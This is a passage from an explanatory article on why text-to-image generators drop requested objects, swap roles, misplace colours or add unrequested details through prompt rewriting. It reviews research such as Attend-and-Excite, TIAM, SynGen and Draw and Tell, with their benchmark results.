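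*LaViSA* (2026) also suggests that clear sentences usually get the intended reading across. It used DALL·E 3 to illustrate 1,503 sentences, each written to express one reading of an ambiguous sentence. Two people then picked the reading that best fitted each picture, and were right more than 90% of the time. But this is an easier test than checking every object, colour and size.

### How models fill in the rest

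A picture has to show some colour even when the prompt doesn't mention one. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "a wedding cake", which may always produce a tall, tiered, white cake. Reporting bias probably contributes to defaults like this. If most wedding cakes in captioned images are white but few captions mention the colour, a model learns to associate the words "wedding cake" with white.

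A model may be able to draw more than it does by default. *DIMCIM* (2025) found that an older diffusion model, LDM 2.1, drew refrigerators in few colours when the prompt named none, but could produce other colours on request. In a model whose training data was known, the variety of its default images correlated strongly with the variety of its training images, with some exceptions. Users can therefore often get the refrigerator colour they want by naming it, but they have to realise beforehand that the choice matters.

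Defaults can also hide from the user that a model failed to interpret part of the prompt. Image generators always produce something, even for terms the model can't interpret. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025) analysed over 750,000 Midjourney pictures and found that unrelated prompts with unknown terms could produce very similar pictures.

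### What prompt rewriting adds

A language model that rewrites the request before generation makes some of the choices that the user left open. OpenAI tells developers that its image tool revises prompts to improve performance. In OpenAI's sample request, a grey tabby cat hugs "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised version says that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a "warm, heartwarming style". The change to the scarf wording resolves an ambiguity much like the one with the telescope, probably as the user intended, but the user didn't ask for the added mood.

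Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar feature, switched on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Its sample prompt is for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh, with no colours named. Of the two rewrites shown, one specifies a black jacket, bow tie and top hat, while the other doesn't specify the hat's colour. Both add a background of blue, yellow and green. The same request can therefore reach the image model with different colours in it, and the user may attribute the difference to the model.

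Developers can give the rewriter rules to limit such additions. Microsoft's instructions for *Lens* require the rewriter to keep every stated object, count and colour. They forbid new main subjects and settings unless the request clearly implies them, and say that added details must not "replace, soften, intensify, or reinterpret" what the user wrote. But the rewriter may add details about materials, lighting and scale where these make the picture clearer, so it can keep the word "large" and still add details that determine what the hat is large compared with.

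Language models given more freedom often add details that the user didn't request. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model revise prompts after a generator got something wrong. The median prompt length rose from 10 words to between 22 and 25. Between 59% and 74% of the revisions added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. One turned "four brown monkeys" into a family of monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. These revisions were training material for image models, so the rates may not apply to the rewriters in commercial products.

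Training an image model on such revisions can also make it add the reviser's usual details by default. Li and colleagues told the reviser to put warm sunset light in every scene, then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the results using two existing methods. The share of the model's pictures that showed a sunset rose from 2.2% to over 80%, though the test prompts didn't ask for one.

Rewriters can also change what the user did say, particularly in unusual requests. *Maestro* (2025) reports that a language model may decide that a fantastical scene is illogical and "fix" it, and that repeated rewriting can take the prompt further from the original request. For example, a rewriter might shrink a hat that the user wanted to be as wide as a car. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the excess detail to rewriters working without seeing an image. It reports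 that showing the rewriter an image generated from the original prompt keeps the result closer to what the user intended. However, the rewriter might mistake the generator's defaults in that image for the user's wishes.

Users can judge these additions only if they can see them, and products differ in whether they show the rewritten prompt and let developers switch rewriting off. OpenAI returns the revised prompt to developers along with the picture. Google Cloud lets developers switch the rewriter off, but warns that the pictures may then be worse or match the prompt less well. It returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* says that developers couldn't switch off rewriting for DALL·E 3, which the company retired in March 2026. In Microsoft's example, the rewriter turns "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline"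 into a paragraph with a setting sun, green parks and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.

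## Why do requested objects go missing or turn into more common ones?

An image generator asked for a suitcase and a hat may leave out the hat, an error called omission. It may also merge the requested objects. In *InitNO* (2024), several generators asked for a cat and a rabbit drew cat faces with rabbit ears. Or it may replace what the user asked for with something more common. *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026) reports that images of a snowy beach or a rainbow at night often drift towards more common scenes.

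### How an object disappears

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, explained omission in the early Stable Diffusion models. Cross-attention makes every region of the picture draw on some word of the prompt, but nothing makes every word matter in some region. For "a cat and a frog", omission can happen like this:

1. The picture starts as noise, and both nouns have some influence on it.
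2. "Cat" gets the larger weight in most regions, which leaves less for "frog".
3. Those regions start to look like a cat, which probably makes them match "cat" even better at the next step.
4. If "frog" hasn't gained a strong hold on any region by the time the early steps have set the layout, no frog forms.

Chefer and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in the process. At each of the first 25 of 50 steps, their method finds the most neglected noun by computing

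$$L = \max_{s \in S}\left(1 - \max A_t^s\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of object nouns and $A_t^s$ is the attention map of noun $s$ at step $t$. Suppose "cat" reaches a weight of 0.9 in some region and "frog" never gets above 0.15. Then $L$ is 0.85, and all of it comes from the frog. The method shifts the half-finished picture slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, which strengthens "frog" somewhere. It needs no extra training.

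In a study with 65 people, respondents were shown pictures for prompts with two animals. They chose those from the method that strengthens neglected words 90.7% of the time, and those from the unmodified model 2.3% of the time. So strengthening a neglected word can bring its object back, although these preferences don't show how often both animals appeared. Even when a word has a strong weight, the matching region of the picture sometimes resembles only part of the animal, such as its silhouette.

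### More objects, and luckier seeds

In *TIAM*, Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues (2024) measured how often both objects appear when a prompt names two. They put every ordered pair of 24 everyday objects into a template such as "a photo of a car and an elephant", which gave 552 prompts. They made 64 pictures for each prompt and checked them with an object detector. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the four models they tested.

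| Model | One object requested | Both of two objects | First-named object | Second-named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98 | 41 | 80 | 60 |
| The same with Attend-and-Excite | 96 | 64 | 85 | 75 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 99 | 61 | 83 | 78 |
| The same with Attend-and-Excite | 98 | 65 | 84 | 80 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 99 | 62 | 86 | 76 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws a single requested object about 98% of the time, so it would draw two about 96% of the time ($0.98^2$) if neither affected the other. It drew both only 41% of the time, so requesting one object seems to make the other less likely to appear. In a separate test with up to four objects, the success rate kept falling as objects were added, and getting all four was nearly impossible even with Attend-and-Excite.

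Naming colours in the prompt also made objects go missing more often. On a smaller set of five objects, Stable Diffusion 2 drew both objects in 61% of pictures when the prompt named no colours and in 26% when it did. The 26% includes pictures with the wrong colours. The detector found single objects equally often with and without a requested colour, so the drop doesn't come from the detector failing to recognise objects in unusual colours.

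Every model favours the object named first. CLIP may contribute, because it processes text from left to right, so each word's numbers can depend only on that word and the ones before it. In "a suitcase and a hat", the numbers for "hat" are affected by "suitcase", but not the reverse. However, DeepFloyd IF also favours the first object, and it uses T5, in which every word can draw on every other. Grimal and colleagues suspect that captions usually name the most important thing first and that models learn to give early words more weight, but they didn't test this.

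They also used the same 64 seeds for all 552 prompts to calculate a success rate for each seed. Success rates varied more between seeds of one model than, on average, between models. Some seeds rarely produced two objects, whatever the nouns were. Perhaps the starting noise from those seeds tends to produce one large central shape, which leaves little room for anything else.

A good seed for one model may not be good for another, because each network turns the same noise into a different picture. Within one model, good seeds also seemed to work for new objects, such as a space tiger and a rocket, but Grimal and colleagues show only a few examples. A user who asked for a hat and got a picture without one therefore has a decent reason to try the same prompt again.

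### Does this explanation hold for newer generators?

Stable Diffusion 3, which processes text and image features together, still often leaves out objects when a prompt asks for several similar things. In *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that older test prompts no longer gave the model much trouble. They wrote 90 harder prompts that ask for similar things, such as "a duck and a goose", and made 100 pictures for each. In a sample of these pictures, GPT-4o mini judged that every requested object was present 68.2% of the time for prompts with two objects, 31.2% for three and 22.5% for four. An object detector gave 53.1%, 37.9% and 33.1%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both methods showed a steep fall as the number of objects rose.

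Attend-and-Excite improved GPT-4o mini's figures by only 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points. CONFORM, which separates the attention for different objects, raised success with two objects from 68.2% to 89.5%. For similar objects in Stable Diffusion 3, the main problem therefore seems to be that attention for both words falls on the same place, more than that attention for one word is too weak.

Wei and colleagues traced this overlap to three causes:

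- **Late separation.** The network's early blocks can't tell a bear from a panda. Later blocks can, but by then the early ones have already mixed the two, and the picture may show two pandas.
- **Disagreement between encoders.** The CLIP and T5 versions of "cat" sometimes point to different parts of the picture.
- **Similar shapes.** A duck and a goose look so alike in the early steps that the attention for both gathers in one spot.

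Objects can also merge when the model's attention to them overlaps. In an example from *CoCoNO* (2024), a request for a parrot and a monkey produced two parrots with monkey-like feet because the attention for "monkey" fell on the same region as the attention for "parrot".

Objects also go missing when they don't look alike. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested two open models from 2024 on prompts with two to six objects. The table shows the percentage of pictures that contained every requested object. For comparison, the last row shows what that percentage would be if each object appeared 90% of the time, regardless of how many others there were.

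| | Two objects | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 81 | 63 | 44 | 29 | 18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 82 | 72 | 59 | 38 | 24 |
| FLUX.1 dev with the correction below | 92 | 71 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| If each object appeared 90% of the time | 81 | 73 | 66 | 59 | 53 |

FLUX.1 dev matches the last row with two objects and falls far below it with six, so each extra object seems to make the others less likely to appear. Some of the drop may come from automatic scoring, since detectors can miss small objects in a crowded picture.

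Because these models update the numbers for each word as the picture forms, Baek and colleagues could train simple classifiers to predict from the numbers for a word such as "car", partway through generation, whether the finished picture would contain a car. The best classifier was right 91% of the time. They then worked out how the numbers for missing objects typically differ from those for objects that appear. Pushing a word's numbers further in the "missing" direction makes the network add the object. Pushing them the other way cut FLUX.1 dev's success rate with six objects from 18% to 2%.

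A further test on 100 failed pictures strengthens the case for a causal link. Applying the correction to the missing object's word brought that object back in 70% of cases, while applying it to the words for objects already present did so in only 14%. Timing matters, as it did in 2023. Correcting only the first 5 of 30 steps raised success with two objects from 82% to 88%, and continuing past step 15 added nothing. The correction sometimes goes too far and draws extra copies of an object.

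### Why common pictures win

Competition for space doesn't explain why a snowy beach loses its snow. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation*, give a reason that lies in the denoising itself. At each step, an ideal network's best guess at the clean picture is an average of all the pictures that could lie beneath the noise:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(x_t \mid x_i)\,p(x_i)}{\sum_j q(x_t \mid x_j)\,p(x_j)}$$

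Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $x_i$ is a possible clean picture, $p(x_i)$ is how common that clean picture is in the training data, and $q(x_t \mid x_i)$ is how likely the clean picture is to turn into $x_t$ when noise is added. If a noisy picture fits a smooth frog and a hairy frog equally well, and the training data has 99 smooth frogs for every hairy one, the smooth frogs get 99% of the weight.

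If the training data has few or no hairy frogs, the network has had little chance to learn what one looks like, so its prediction for the prompt "a hairy frog" shifts towards the frogs it was trained on. With enough examples, the prompt should make the prediction an average of hairy frogs only.

*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that, given prompts for flower-patterned animals, Stable Diffusion 3 tended to draw an animal less accurately the rarer it was in LAION's captioned web images. This is only a correlation, and rare animals may be harder to draw for other reasons. But the pictures improved a lot when the model received "flower-patterned bear", a more common combination, for a few early steps before returning to the original prompt. So the model could draw many of these animals but needed a more common prompt at the start.

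*Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* attributes failures on uncommon concepts partly to unbalanced training data, and reports that models can generate these concepts correctly from a carefully chosen seed.

### Who is chasing whom?

Sometimes both objects appear but swap roles. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, built a test called RoleBench from ten actions, such as chasing, riding and feeding. Each action has a usual version ("cat chasing mouse") and a reversed one ("mouse chasing cat"). For a picture $I$ made from prompt $c$, with $c^{\text{rev}}$ as the same prompt with the roles swapped, the directional bias is

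$$\beta = \text{VQAScore}(I, c^{\text{rev}}) - \text{VQAScore}(I, c)$$

A positive $\beta$ means that the picture fits the swapped prompt better than the one the model received. On the usual versions, the five models scored between −23.6 and −33.6 points, so they mostly got the roles right. On the reversed versions, every model had a positive score, from 10.1 for AuraFlow2 to 23.1 for Stable Diffusion XL. DALL·E 3 scored 16.0.

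Rarity alone can't easily explain this, because the models did much better on "mouse chasing boy", which is also an unusual scene. DALL·E 3 scored −11.8 on combinations like that. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that much of the problem comes from having a common opposite, since there are many pictures of cats chasing mice but few of boys chasing mice. This seems plausible, although they had to estimate frequency indirectly because the models' training data isn't public. The reversed versions were on average about a fifth as common as the usual ones in Google search counts. VQAScore is also weak on relations and may be biased towards the familiar reading.

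They then trained Stable Diffusion XL on scenes such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat, without showing it a mouse chasing a cat. The model's bias on the reversed prompts fell from 23.1 to 7.9, and people preferred the new pictures to the original model's in 69% of comparisons. But the improvement is smaller than the bias score suggests, because the pictures' fit to the actual prompt rose only from 56.6 to 57.9, while their fit to the prompt with the roles swapped fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The training seems to have reduced wrong scenes much more than it increased right ones.

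### Hairy frogs and banana-shaped apples

Park and colleagues also created RareBench, a set of 320 prompts for things that hardly exist, such as "a banana-shaped apple" or "a hairy shark and two wigged octopuses". GPT-4o and human graders used a rubric to score how well each picture matched its prompt, so the scores out of 100 are not percentages of correct pictures.

Their remedy uses a language model to suggest a similar but more common request, such as a furry dog for a furry frog. The generator alternates between the two prompts in the early steps, then finishes with the original. This raised Stable Diffusion 3's average score over the eight categories from 61.5 to 75.7 when GPT-4o judged the images, but only from 67.0 to 73.7 when people did. Lee and colleagues, who adjust the mix of the two prompts at every step, report 84.1, also judged by GPT-4o. Both papers used a single seed, which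 is a real weakness because results vary a lot between seeds. GPT-4o also seems to overstate the gains, since human judges found a smaller improvement.

Clearer wording helps with some of these prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased them, Stable Diffusion 3's score rose from 71.9 to 85.6 on unusual actions but fell from 76.3 to 65.6 on unusual shapes. A diamond-shaped durian remained extremely hard to generate even with careful paraphrasing. *ADAPT* (2026) notes that Attend-and-Excite, which strengthens attention to words in the prompt, still struggles with extremely rare requests such as "a horned bearded spotted raccoon smiling", probably because more attention to a word can't produce a combination the network never learned.

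### How much of this remains in 2026?

The best models now rarely leave out ordinary objects, as the GenEval 2 results showed. But some other products, such as Ideogram 3.0, still often leave out a requested element on difficult prompts.

It is less clear how much the newest models still favour common scenes, because researchers often study the problem with older generators. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), from July, uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 by default, and the RoleBench results above all come from models released by 2024. Newer models probably do better on both tests. But they probably still get some roles wrong, since recent models got many GenEval 2 relations wrong, such as "chasing".

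## Why does a colour end up on the wrong object?

Given the prompt "a teal suitcase and an orange hat", a generator may draw both objects but swap their colours or make both teal. To get the colours right, it has to keep "teal" linked to "suitcase" from the prompt to the picture. That link can weaken in the text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers, or in the attention layers, which use those numbers to shape the picture.

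### In the text encoder

CLIP, the encoder in older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, is bad at telling which adjective belongs to which noun. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) paired each photograph with a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and the same caption with its two adjectives swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption in 62% of 28,748 tests, where guessing would get 50%. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour, because the model treats a caption much like an unordered collection of words.

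The likely reason is that CLIP learned by matching captions to images, which seldom requires knowing which colour goes with which object. The wrong captions it had to reject would rarely include one with the colours swapped. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words in the captions of two standard photo collections. Most models matched the shuffled captions to the photographs almost as well as they matched the originals.

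Training on images and captions doesn't have to produce this weakness. Two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, scored 88% and 87% on the test with swapped adjectives. CLIP itself improved after extra training that included captions with the words in the wrong order.

CLIP may also encode more about the pairing than these tests suggest. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed that CLIP scored 50% to 56%, little better than chance, when matching computer-made scenes to captions with right or swapped properties. They then trained simple classifiers to read each object's colour or other property from CLIP's numbers for the caption alone. The classifiers were right at least 99% of the time, even for combinations of object and property that weren't in their training data. The caption's numbers therefore contain the pairing,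 but it gets lost when CLIP compares text with images.

That near-perfect score calls for some caution. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a text encoder to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and a classifier still scored 85% using the numbers that encoder produced. The test also used a single list of numbers for the whole caption, whereas an image generator receives one list for each token and could still fail to use information that a classifier can find.

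*Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) examined the list of numbers that CLIP produces for each token. CLIP's training scores only the list for the end-of-text marker, so nothing directly teaches the model what the list for "suitcase" should contain. Stable Diffusion also repeats the end marker until every prompt is 77 tokens long, so most of the lists for a short prompt are padding.

This padding affects colours. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the end and padding lists for "blue apple" with those for "apple", the generator ignored the blue, even though the list for the word "apple" still came from the "blue apple" prompt. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps for the two nouns stayed separate, but the maps for the padding mixed the two objects. A region where the car is forming could therefore pick up the bird's colour from the padding. Zhuang and colleagues support this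 with examples, so it isn't clear how many errors the padding causes.

Their remedy gives a better idea of how much the encoding matters. It changes the list for each object noun and leaves the image network alone. In simplified form, the new list for "suitcase" is

$$\hat{c} = c + \alpha\,(c_{\text{teal}} - c_{\text{plain}}) - \beta\,(c_{\text{orange}} - c_{\text{plain}})$$

Here $c$ is the original list for "suitcase" in the full prompt. The other three lists are for the same word in "teal suitcase", "suitcase" on its own and "orange suitcase", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the change. The formula moves "suitcase" towards teal and away from orange. The method estimates the differences in the formula from five similar objects, because a single object gave unreliable results.

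Human annotators checked 2,400 pictures for each method. Of the objects that appeared, 59% had the right colour with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 74% did with the changed lists. Better encoding can therefore prevent many of this old model's colour errors, but about a quarter of the objects still had the wrong colour.

### In the attention layers

Each region of the emerging picture takes a weighted average of the words in the prompt. Suppose a region scores $s_t$ for "teal" and $s_o$ for "orange". The other words cancel out when comparing the two colours, and teal's share of their combined weight is

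$$\frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t}+e^{s_o}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_o-s_t}}$$

The table applies this to "a teal suitcase and an orange hat", with made-up scores.

| Region | Score for "teal" | Score for "orange" | Teal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Hat, with the colours well separated | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Hat, with "teal" spread over both objects | 2.5 | 3 | 38% |
| Hat, with "teal" ahead of "orange" | 3 | 2.5 | 62% |

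In the last row, both objects lean towards teal, which is leakage. If "orange" also scored higher than "teal" in the suitcase region, the colours would swap. Teal's share in the hat region can become very small but never reaches zero. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for leakage: attention mixes information from everywhere, and no rule reserves a word for one object.

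A 38% share of the weight doesn't make the hat 38% teal, because the network repeats this operation in many layers and at many steps, and later layers can correct a small error. The encoder can also mix the words together. CLIP processes text from left to right, so its numbers for "hat" can already contain traces of "teal", and a region that attends only to "hat" may still receive some information about teal.

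An image generator can carry weak signals for the wrong colour even when the picture looks right. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced which internal signals made the cup blue in pictures of "a red apple and a blue cup". It also found signals for red, ten to a hundred times weaker than the main ones. Greatly strengthening them turned the cup red with three of five random seeds. With the other two, the red signals were absent, and the same change coloured the background instead. The apple's colour can therefore reach the cup this way, but because the boost was artificial, the result is little evidence of how often that happens in normal use.

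A colour word can also change which object the model matches to the noun. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) gave a diffusion model existing pictures of a carrot and an aubergine along with different prompts. The model's attention for "carrot" fell on the carrot for "an orange carrot", but moved to the aubergine for "a purple carrot". Shapes can similarly spread to the wrong object. With a prompt for a square table, square forms appeared on a round clock nearby.

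Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image tokens together, but the mixing still occurs. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) divides their attention weights into four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. One of these blocks lets image regions draw on words, as cross-attention did in older generators. In both designs, image regions also draw on one another, so a colour could spread from the suitcase to the hat without going through the words again.

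### How often does it happen?

Chai and colleagues measured the effect with the 35 of the 140 named web colours that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 could reliably produce on single objects. They matched each colour with three that look similar and three that look very different, and wrote five prompts for each pair, such as "a skyblue colored backpack and a hotpink colored chair". They left out objects with a strong colour of their own, such as bananas. They made the single-object prompts by removing the second object from the two-object prompts.

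Software outlined each object, grouped its pixels into five colours and picked the one closest to the requested shade. The object passed if that colour covered at least a fifth of it and was at a CIELAB distance of less than 10 from the requested shade. This test matched people's judgements better than the alternative cut-offs Chai and colleagues tried, but only moderately well. It passed 64% of the colours that people accepted and failed 69% of those they rejected. The table shows the percentage of objects that passed. In the last column, objects with the colour requested for the other object also count as passing.

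| Model | One object | Two objects, similar colours | Two objects, very different colours | Very different colours, either one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51 | 38 | 28 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53 | 36 | 30 | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61 | 33 | 26 | 50 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 56 | 54 | 49 | 51 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1's score fell by 35 percentage points when the prompt added a second object in a very different colour. Counting either requested colour as correct reduced the drop by 24 points, so about two-thirds of it came from colours on the wrong object. Similar colours caused fewer failures, probably because swapping them changes each object less.

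FLUX's accuracy, by contrast, fell by only 7 points, and accepting either requested colour recovered 2 of those points. Most of its failures were shades that matched neither requested colour, and it made many such errors with single objects too. The average distances from the requested colour suggest somewhat more leakage. FLUX was off by 11.5 units with one object and 15.2 with two very different colours, and accepting either colour reduced the second figure to 12.2. Some objects therefore seem to have drifted towards the other colour without getting close enough to count as a match. In one example, a gift box and its ribbon were meant to be cornflower blue and mint green, but both came out greenish blue.

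Chai and colleagues had selected colours that the Stable Diffusion models could produce, so Stable Diffusion 2.1's higher score than FLUX on single objects doesn't show that it is better at colour. The drop in score from one object to two is more informative because both tests use the same colours.

On prompts with three coloured objects, FLUX got 48% of the colours right and Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 23%, both only slightly below their results with two.

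### Does correcting the attention help?

If misdirected attention causes leakage, redirecting it should reduce leakage without new training. SynGen, a method for Stable Diffusion, does this by using the prompt's grammar to match each adjective to its noun. While the picture forms, it increases the overlap between the attention maps for "teal" and "suitcase", and reduces the overlap between the map for "teal" and those for "orange" and "hat".

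StructureDiffusion also uses the grammar of the prompt to adjust cross-attention, but it doesn't force the maps apart in this way. Chai and colleagues tested both methods and three other corrections. Attend-and-Excite strengthens attention to neglected nouns, RichText pushes each object towards a specified colour, and Bounded Attention uses boxes to mark where each object should go. The table compares each method with the model it modifies. The first column gives the average distance from the requested colour, where lower is better, and the others give the percentage of objects that passed.

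| Method | Average distance, one object | One object | Similar colours | Very different colours | Either one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 12.0 | 51 | 38 | 28 | 45 |
| with Attend-and-Excite | 14.1 | 55 | 46 | 38 | 46 |
| with StructureDiffusion | 12.9 | 58 | 39 | 39 | 55 |
| with SynGen | 13.3 | 45 | 49 | 56 | 57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 53 | 36 | 30 | 48 |
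| with RichText | 22.2 | 29 | 35 | 30 | 32 |
| with Bounded Attention | 15.7 | 43 | 55 | 29 | 48 |

SynGen raised the accuracy for very different colours from 28% to 56%. Counting either colour as correct then raised it by only one more percentage point, so almost none of the remaining failures were swaps or leaks. This is good evidence that misdirected attention causes most of the leakage in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because SynGen redirects attention without changing the network's weights or the text encoder.

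StructureDiffusion also raised accuracy, but accepting either colour still added 16 points, about as many as for the unmodified model. SynGen's own paper, *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (2023), had people judge whether properties appeared on the right objects and whether they also appeared on the wrong ones. On one set of prompts, Stable Diffusion scored 59% for correct binding and 69% for incorrect binding. These can add up to more than 100%, because teal can appear on both the suitcase and the hat. StructureDiffusion hardly differed from Stable Diffusion here too, at 56% and 68%, while SynGen scored 95% and 24%. SynGen's gains were smaller on two harder sets. On one made up of natural descriptions, it raised correct binding from 53% to 64%.

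All five corrections increased the average colour distance on single objects, where there is no second colour to keep apart. RichText nearly doubled it. With Attend-and-Excite and StructureDiffusion, more objects passed even though the average got worse, probably because a few objects were much further from the requested shade. Chai and colleagues suggest that SynGen's strict separation exaggerates the difference between colours that should look similar, which would explain its smaller gain on pairs of similar colours.

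Their own correction edits a finished picture. It first removes the colours from the prompt, leaving "a suitcase and a hat", and records the attention maps for the two nouns. It then steers the full prompt's maps towards these cleaner ones and separately pushes each object towards its exact colour. On Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures with very different colours, this raised accuracy by 24 points, compared with 13 without the attention step and 10 without the colour step. On FLUX's pictures, the full method raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

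### Making the model describe its picture

The way diffusion models learn may also encourage mixed colours. *Draw and Tell*, from November 2026, explains why with a simplified calculation. Suppose that, partway through generation, the network gives a probability $p$ that the hat should be orange and $1-p$ that it should be teal. The prediction that minimises the average error is a blend of the two pictures. The blend adds an error proportional to

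$$p(1-p)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the picture with an orange hat and the one with a teal hat. If the hat is small, $\Delta$ is small too, and training barely penalises a colour somewhere between the two.

A written description has to name one colour. If the network must also predict that word, its uncertainty costs at least

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which doesn't depend on the hat's size. A hat that covers a tenth of the suitcase's area counts for roughly a tenth as much in the image error, but its colour takes one word, just like the suitcase's.

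*Draw and Tell* trains an image model to write a description of each picture as it draws. Both come from the same internal signals, so when the model writes the wrong colour, training also adjusts the part that draws. The model doesn't use the description to make the picture, so users can switch the writing off without changing the picture or slowing the model down. Training used about 115,000 pictures with descriptions, and 99% of a sample of those descriptions gave objects' colours.

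The table shows the percentage of GenEval's two-colour prompts that its automatic scorer marked correct. The control had the same extra training on the same pictures, but without writing descriptions.

| | Original model | Control | *Draw and Tell* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 53.8 | 62.3 | 67.0 |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | 59.0 | 63.5 | 68.8 |

Writing also seemed to halve leakage. Across the two models, the scorer rejected 30 of the control's pictures and 14 of *Draw and Tell*'s because an object had the other object's colour. But these counts cover only the 148 pairs, out of 800, on which the scorer's verdicts differed. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the scorer's choice in only 79 of those 148. Over all 800 pairs, the judge preferred each method 220 times.

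The size of the benefit also varies with the random seed used in training. When the researchers repeated the training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two more seeds, the average advantage on two-colour prompts shrank from 4.7 points to 1.9, and *Draw and Tell* was ahead with two of the three seeds. Writing descriptions probably helps with colour binding, but it may well reduce leakage by less than half.

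### Is attention itself to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether better training can solve the problem or generators need a different design. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey presented at the AAAI conference, argues for a different design. It claims that attention, which works with continuous weights, is fundamentally unsuited to strict requirements such as "exactly three" or "no flowers", and that bigger models won't fix this.

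Their main argument is that requirements interfere with one another. If a model meets each of three requirements 70% of the time, it should meet all three about 34% of the time ($0.7^3$). Vatsa and colleagues illustrate interference with a model that manages only about 20%. They measure it as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual success rate}}{\text{success rate if the requirements were independent}}$$

which gives about 0.58 in this example. A value of 1 would mean no interference.

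Human evaluations in GenEval 2 show something similar, but only for long prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, $\rho$ is about 0.97 on three-atom prompts and about 0.2 on ten-atom prompts. The interference is real, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause, since a model trained on few accurately captioned images of many objects would probably fail in the same way.

Vatsa and colleagues list a shortage of training examples among the causes. They report that only about 0.4% of captions in COCO, a standard photo collection, contain an explicit negation such as "no" or "without", and that fewer than 2% of training samples show more than five objects. They also note that satisfying many spatial requirements at once is NP-hard in general, meaning roughly that the hardest cases may need an enormous search. That difficulty would apply to any design, but it has little bearing on a prompt with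 two objects and two colours.

The claim about size has the least support. The survey supports it only by citing the reports on Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3, and adds no new measurements. It also concentrates on negation, counting and spatial relations, and mentions colour binding only briefly. Its case is stronger for counting, which even the best models still often get wrong.

The best evidence against a fixed limit is that models built on attention have become much better at simple prompts since 2023. According to the human grades for GenEval, three of these models, FLUX.1 dev, Bagel and Qwen-Image, succeed on about 95% of its prompts when the wording is detailed. Those prompts include the two-colour ones, so attention doesn't prevent a model from putting each colour on the right object. However, these models differ from the older ones in size, training data, text encoder and other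 ways, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

The control in *Draw and Tell* better isolates the effect of training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with its design unchanged, was trained further on pictures that a vision-language model had checked against their prompts. Where a picture differed from its prompt in some details, the vision-language model corrected the prompt. This training raised the score on two-colour prompts by 8.5 points. The further gain from writing descriptions was smaller. Some of the 8.5-point gain may come from the pictures themselves, which another image generator had made.

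More pictures and longer captions don't automatically help. The same kind of extra training on a similar number of pictures from another collection slightly lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5's overall GenEval score, from 68.4 to 67.6. Adding the detailed descriptions to the training prompts in the first collection hardly changed the two-colour score, which was 63.0 with them and 62.3 without. The evidence therefore favours captions that match their pictures, but it doesn't show that longer captions help a model put colours on the right objects. Extra training is also a weaker test of better captions than training a model on them from the start.

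It is harder to say how much language-model encoders contribute. FLUX.2 klein uses one and scored 59.0 on the two-colour prompts before any extra training, compared with 53.8 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses CLIP and T5. But the two models differ in many other ways, and a 5-point gap is small for a scorer that makes this many mistakes. The encoder can't be the whole explanation, since SynGen removed most of the leakage from a model that still used CLIP.

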